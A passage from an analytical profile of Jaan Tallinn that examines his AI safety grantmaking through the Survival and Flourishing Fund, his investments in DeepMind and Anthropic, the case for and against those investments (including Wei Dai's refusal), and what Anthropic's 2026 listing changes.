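The change lasted into 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants. By the same classification, governance and advocacy received about $16.3 million (47%) and alignment research $6.2 million (18%). Funding for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, rose from $505,000 to $2,035,000, and funding for the AI Policy Institute rose from $142,000 to $1,635,000. The governance figure includes $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former research organisation that now campaigns for an international treaty.

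The Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million that year, compared with a planned $2–4 million. All the Recommenders combined directed $11.82 million to projects aimed at freedom, either alone or together with fairness, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money went to projects that did not target freedom. SFF noted that Recommenders had often crossed track boundaries, which made the tracks less distinct.

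For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million. It kept the tracks and added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2–4 million each. The organisers wanted to reach causes they had rarely funded, so AI's share of the money may fall even if Tallinn's view of AI's danger stays the same.

By April 2026 he had changed his method again. He told Hsu on Manifold that talking to legislators had not got far with the current US administration, so he was now trying to build public demand for rules, which politicians could then act on. FLI had released a statement in 2025 asking that no one rush to build superintelligence before scientists and the public broadly supported it. He said polls showed that people in the West disliked AI, but that few would name it if asked what was going badly in the world. He thought campaigners should say what they were actually worried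 about, which in his case was still extinction, and he did not want to win people over by talking about jobs.

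## Investments in DeepMind and Anthropic, and the case against them

When Tallinn helped launch the pause letter in March 2023, he was already an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies he wanted to stop. People often ask him why he invests in a technology he fears. In 2023 and 2024 he stressed the influence he might have over the companies, but by 2025 he mainly defended the investments by pointing to what he could do with the profits.

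### How he came to invest

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, and sat on its board. Google bought the company in 2014, which left the early investors without shares to vote. These details come from Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, based on an April 2023 interview with him.

Tallinn nearly backed OpenAI as well. He offered to pay for safety research there and regularly met Dario Amodei, a key figure in its work on language models, but he put no money in. When he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to start a company, Tallinn contacted him immediately. Forbes.kz instead reports that Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors, though both accounts could be true.

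The new company was Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million Series A, the first large sale of shares to outside investors. The EA Forum entry on Anthropic lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the other investors.

Tallinn did not take a seat on the board. He wanted someone there who shared his worries, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher who had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On Hsu's podcast in April 2026, he added that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at FLI. Hsu also suggested that Tallinn had a permanent observer seat, which normally lets someone attend board meetings without voting. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected this, but said that as the board had grown, each stakeholder had less and less of a voice.

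On Manifold in spring 2024, Tallinn told Hsu that he invested in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who did not care about the danger. He said his main constraint was not to accelerate the companies, so he was "always like a small investor". This is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's Series A, since a lead investor normally negotiates the terms and often puts in the most money. He may have meant that his stake was small compared with later investments, such as the $500 million of non-voting shares that the crypto exchange FTX bought about a year afterwards. But that would not describe his position when Anthropic was getting started.

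Tallinn's aims also conflict. An investor needs a large stake to influence a company or crowd out careless investors, but a small one to avoid speeding the company up. The investors he displaced also still had their money and could put it into Anthropic's next round or a rival.

### What he thinks of the labs

From the beginning, Tallinn saw the main danger of backing Anthropic. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". Another lab could increase competition and make every lab move faster.

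This worry reflected a pattern in which each group tried to improve on the last and added another lab. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told the writer Yascha Mounk that DeepMind's scientific founders met at a safety lecture, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough.

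According to Tallinn, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom he has known since about 2011, hoped to build a comfortable lead in AI and then stop and use the time to make the technology safer. Tallinn says this plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas moved between the companies and none of them stayed far ahead. His own account therefore includes Anthropic, which he funded, among the companies that closed off the plan. OpenAI had probably ruined it already, but Anthropic made it harder to revive.

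In 2023, Tallinn still thought Anthropic was much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. He gave it credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns, and for "Constitutional AI", a method that constrains a model with written principles. But he added that its people were handling dangerous things, and said, "I'm not sure if anyone should be".

By then his hopes of influence had suffered a setback, because Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed the pause letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said, complaining that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the problem. A year later he was still investing in AI, though a full-time team made most of the decisions. He told Hsu that his reasons were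 still to have a voice in the companies and to displace money from careless investors.

By April 2026 Tallinn was on good terms with the heads of most of the leading AI companies and respected them. He thought many of them sincerely believed in the danger, and he was encouraged that at Davos that January Amodei and Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown. He described Anthropic as probably more consensus-based than its rivals because its seven co-founders had been fairly equal from the start. He described OpenAI as probably "mostly a Sam show", though he had not spoken to Altman for about two years. He guessed that 10–15% of the people at the core of some big labs would welcome machines as humanity's successors, and one well-known researcher had told him not to worry because humans were a disposable species.

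Tallinn does not think good intentions among company leaders are enough. He described the companies as locked in a cutthroat race, in which one that slows down alone drops out while the others carry on. The first serious counterexample he could name was Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its model Mythos. Asked whether he had helped cause the delay, he said "not directly". The decision supports his view that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but it is not evidence that his shares gave him influence.

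### Investing and giving away the profits

Tallinn gave a different defence in a forum discussion in 2025. He described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and pointed out that Moskovitz and FLI had followed similar policies. He was open to improving it, but any improvement had to take three things into account:

1. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative worlds he could imagine, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start.
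2. The richer he is, the more he gives.
3. His giving matters more in worlds where AI advances faster.

If the first premise is true, Tallinn's investment does little harm, because the company would have had the money anyway. The other two premises give a reason to prefer AI shares to other shares, even at the same expected return. As an example with invented figures, suppose a donor must choose between AI shares and a general index fund, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely.

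| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI shares | $35M | $5M | $20M |
| Value of the index fund | $20M | $20M | $20M |
| Good done by each $1M given | 3 | 1 | |
| Total good from the AI shares | 105 | 5 | 55 |
| Total good from the index fund | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Both investments are worth $20 million on average, but the AI shares do more good because they pay out when money is most useful. This result depends heavily on the third premise. Fast progress makes the danger more urgent, but it also leaves less time for a grant to train a researcher or change a law. If each $1 million did 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, the AI shares would average 25 and the index fund would still average 40. Tallinn's premise is that the need is greater when AI moves fast, but the argument also requires that money achieves more then.

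Tallinn's funding of AI safety research may also achieve less than he hopes because the research could make AI more capable. When a critic asked whether the safety work he had paid for made up for the extra competition between labs, Tallinn replied that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether something does more good than harm) "sucks" and that it comes up repeatedly in discussions of his grants. His worry about making AI more capable applies less to grants for groups trying to restrict AI, which had become a larger part of his giving by 2024.

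### Was he replaceable?

The first premise is fairly convincing as far as money goes. The critic, who also thought Tallinn's policy measures too soft, suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz. Tallinn was certain that it would not have, and thought it might even have got a better valuation from other investors. The critic accepted that venture capitalists could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars.

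Anthropic may have been able to sell its shares for more, but Tallinn said the founders sold to him because they did not want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part in their early strategy. His money was therefore worth more to them than other investors' money, because it gave them the freedom they wanted and perhaps a reputation as well.

The critic argued that people could reasonably take an investment as an endorsement of the company's existence. Tallinn agreed, and said that this signal had made him hesitate at the time and that he had discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and a colleague. He still did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

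He also granted that "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic with its first hires, though he was unsure. His comments to Hsu the following year make this more likely. He said that AI leaders who acknowledge the existential risk have more legitimacy with their staff, many of whom understand it themselves. He thought the billions that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had paid for talent were some evidence that dismissing the risk costs a company money. If a reputation for taking the danger seriously attracts engineers, having a well-known funder of AI safety lead the first round would have strengthened that reputation. A venture capital firm could have supplied the same money in 2021, but it could hardly have had the same effect on Anthropic's reputation.

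In the invented example, the AI shares did 15 units more good than the index fund. If an endorsement helped a lab hire people and move faster, and this did more than 15 units of harm, the harm would outweigh that advantage. Nobody knows the real figures, but the harm from an endorsement isn't zero just because other investors would have supplied the same money.

The critic suggested that Tallinn publish any serious concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers thinking of applying would then know what to watch for, and the executives would be easier to hold to account. Tallinn did not address this suggestion in his reply. Following it would have had little downside for him unless the founders had then refused his money, and a refusal would have shown how much they valued his endorsement.

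The worry that investors find it harder to criticise a company later fits Tallinn less well. Early in December 2026, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the BBC that the process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop". Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he even welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. His position could still be self-interested, because the moratorium on training he wants would leave existing models in use and so protect the companies already in front. But it would also remove much of the growth that investors in those companies are paying for.

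Owning shares could still influence him in less visible ways. He mostly criticizes the AI race and frontier training in general, and when he compares the labs, he tends to judge Anthropic favorably. He may be right, but his shares make the comparison harder to trust.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and safety views, or to take part in activities he thought increased existential risk. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company. None of these reasons depends on whether Anthropic could find the money elsewhere, so Tallinn's first premise does not address them. Tallinn was willing to own shares but not to take a board seat, where he saw a similar conflict of interest.

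Tallinn cited Dai's decision when he conceded that the usual criticism of his investments was fair under functional decision theory (FDT). In FDT, people choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons like them. For example, someone who doubts that a single vote will change an election will probably still vote after considering what would happen if all similar voters stayed home. By the same reasoning, a worried investor should consider what would happen if every worried investor bought shares in AI labs.

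Dai rejected this account of his decision. He said he was too confused about how to apply such theories to endorse using them here, and relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that human decisions are barely correlated in the sense FDT needs. Because people differ in their attitudes to risk and giving, their moral views and their intuitions about AI safety, he thought a person's choices might be correlated with those of few others besides copies of that person in other possible universes. Tallinn apologised for misdescribing him and explained that he used "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts. He still considered the two of them similar enough for that approach to apply.

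Dai is probably right about the theory, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Investors talk to each other and notice who else is in a round. The critic argued that the people around Tallinn could have agreed not to help another lab get started, but admitted that this might have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the community its influence over them. Venture capitalists might have funded the company anyway, though they would have had to do it without the small group of investors known for worrying about AI.

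### What the stock-market listing changes

The main weakness of Tallinn's policy in 2025 was that he could not easily sell his shares. He acknowledged that if advanced AI arrived very soon, the policy "does not work too well". This is worse than an ordinary delay because it matters most when AI advances fast, which is when the shares are supposed to pay off. If the donor in the table cannot sell in time in that case, the average good done by the AI shares falls from 55 to 2.5. They do more good than the index fund only if the chance of selling in time is above about 71%.

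Anthropic's listing in November 2026 removed much of this difficulty, because Tallinn's shares now have a market price and buyers. The company raised about $81 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, described enormous gains for its co-founders, early employees and investors. It is unclear how many shares Tallinn owns or when he may sell them, and early shareholders often have to wait several months after a listing. Unlike his 2020 pledge, his 2025 statement set no amount or date for spending the proceeds, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether he is following it.

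Once Tallinn is free to sell his Anthropic shares, he can choose whether to keep them. Selling would take no money away from Anthropic, because the buyer would pay Tallinn. It would end the conflict of interest that worried Dai, but the buyer would get any later gains and might not spend them on safety. Tallinn's forecast is a reason to sell early, because grants need time to work and he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control.

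The listing greatly weakens the argument that investing in Anthropic gives an investor influence over it. Amodei and six others together control 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so the other shareholders cannot outvote them even if they all agree.

It may also reduce the need for Tallinn's money. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The founders' part alone was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price before the listing. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be about 16 times what Tallinn gave to all causes in 2024. However, the founders' promise is voluntary and they can revoke it (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They may also prefer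 other causes. Their giving could benefit technical safety research, but people who run a frontier lab seem unlikely to fund a campaign to halt frontier training, so Tallinn would be much harder to replace as a funder of that work.
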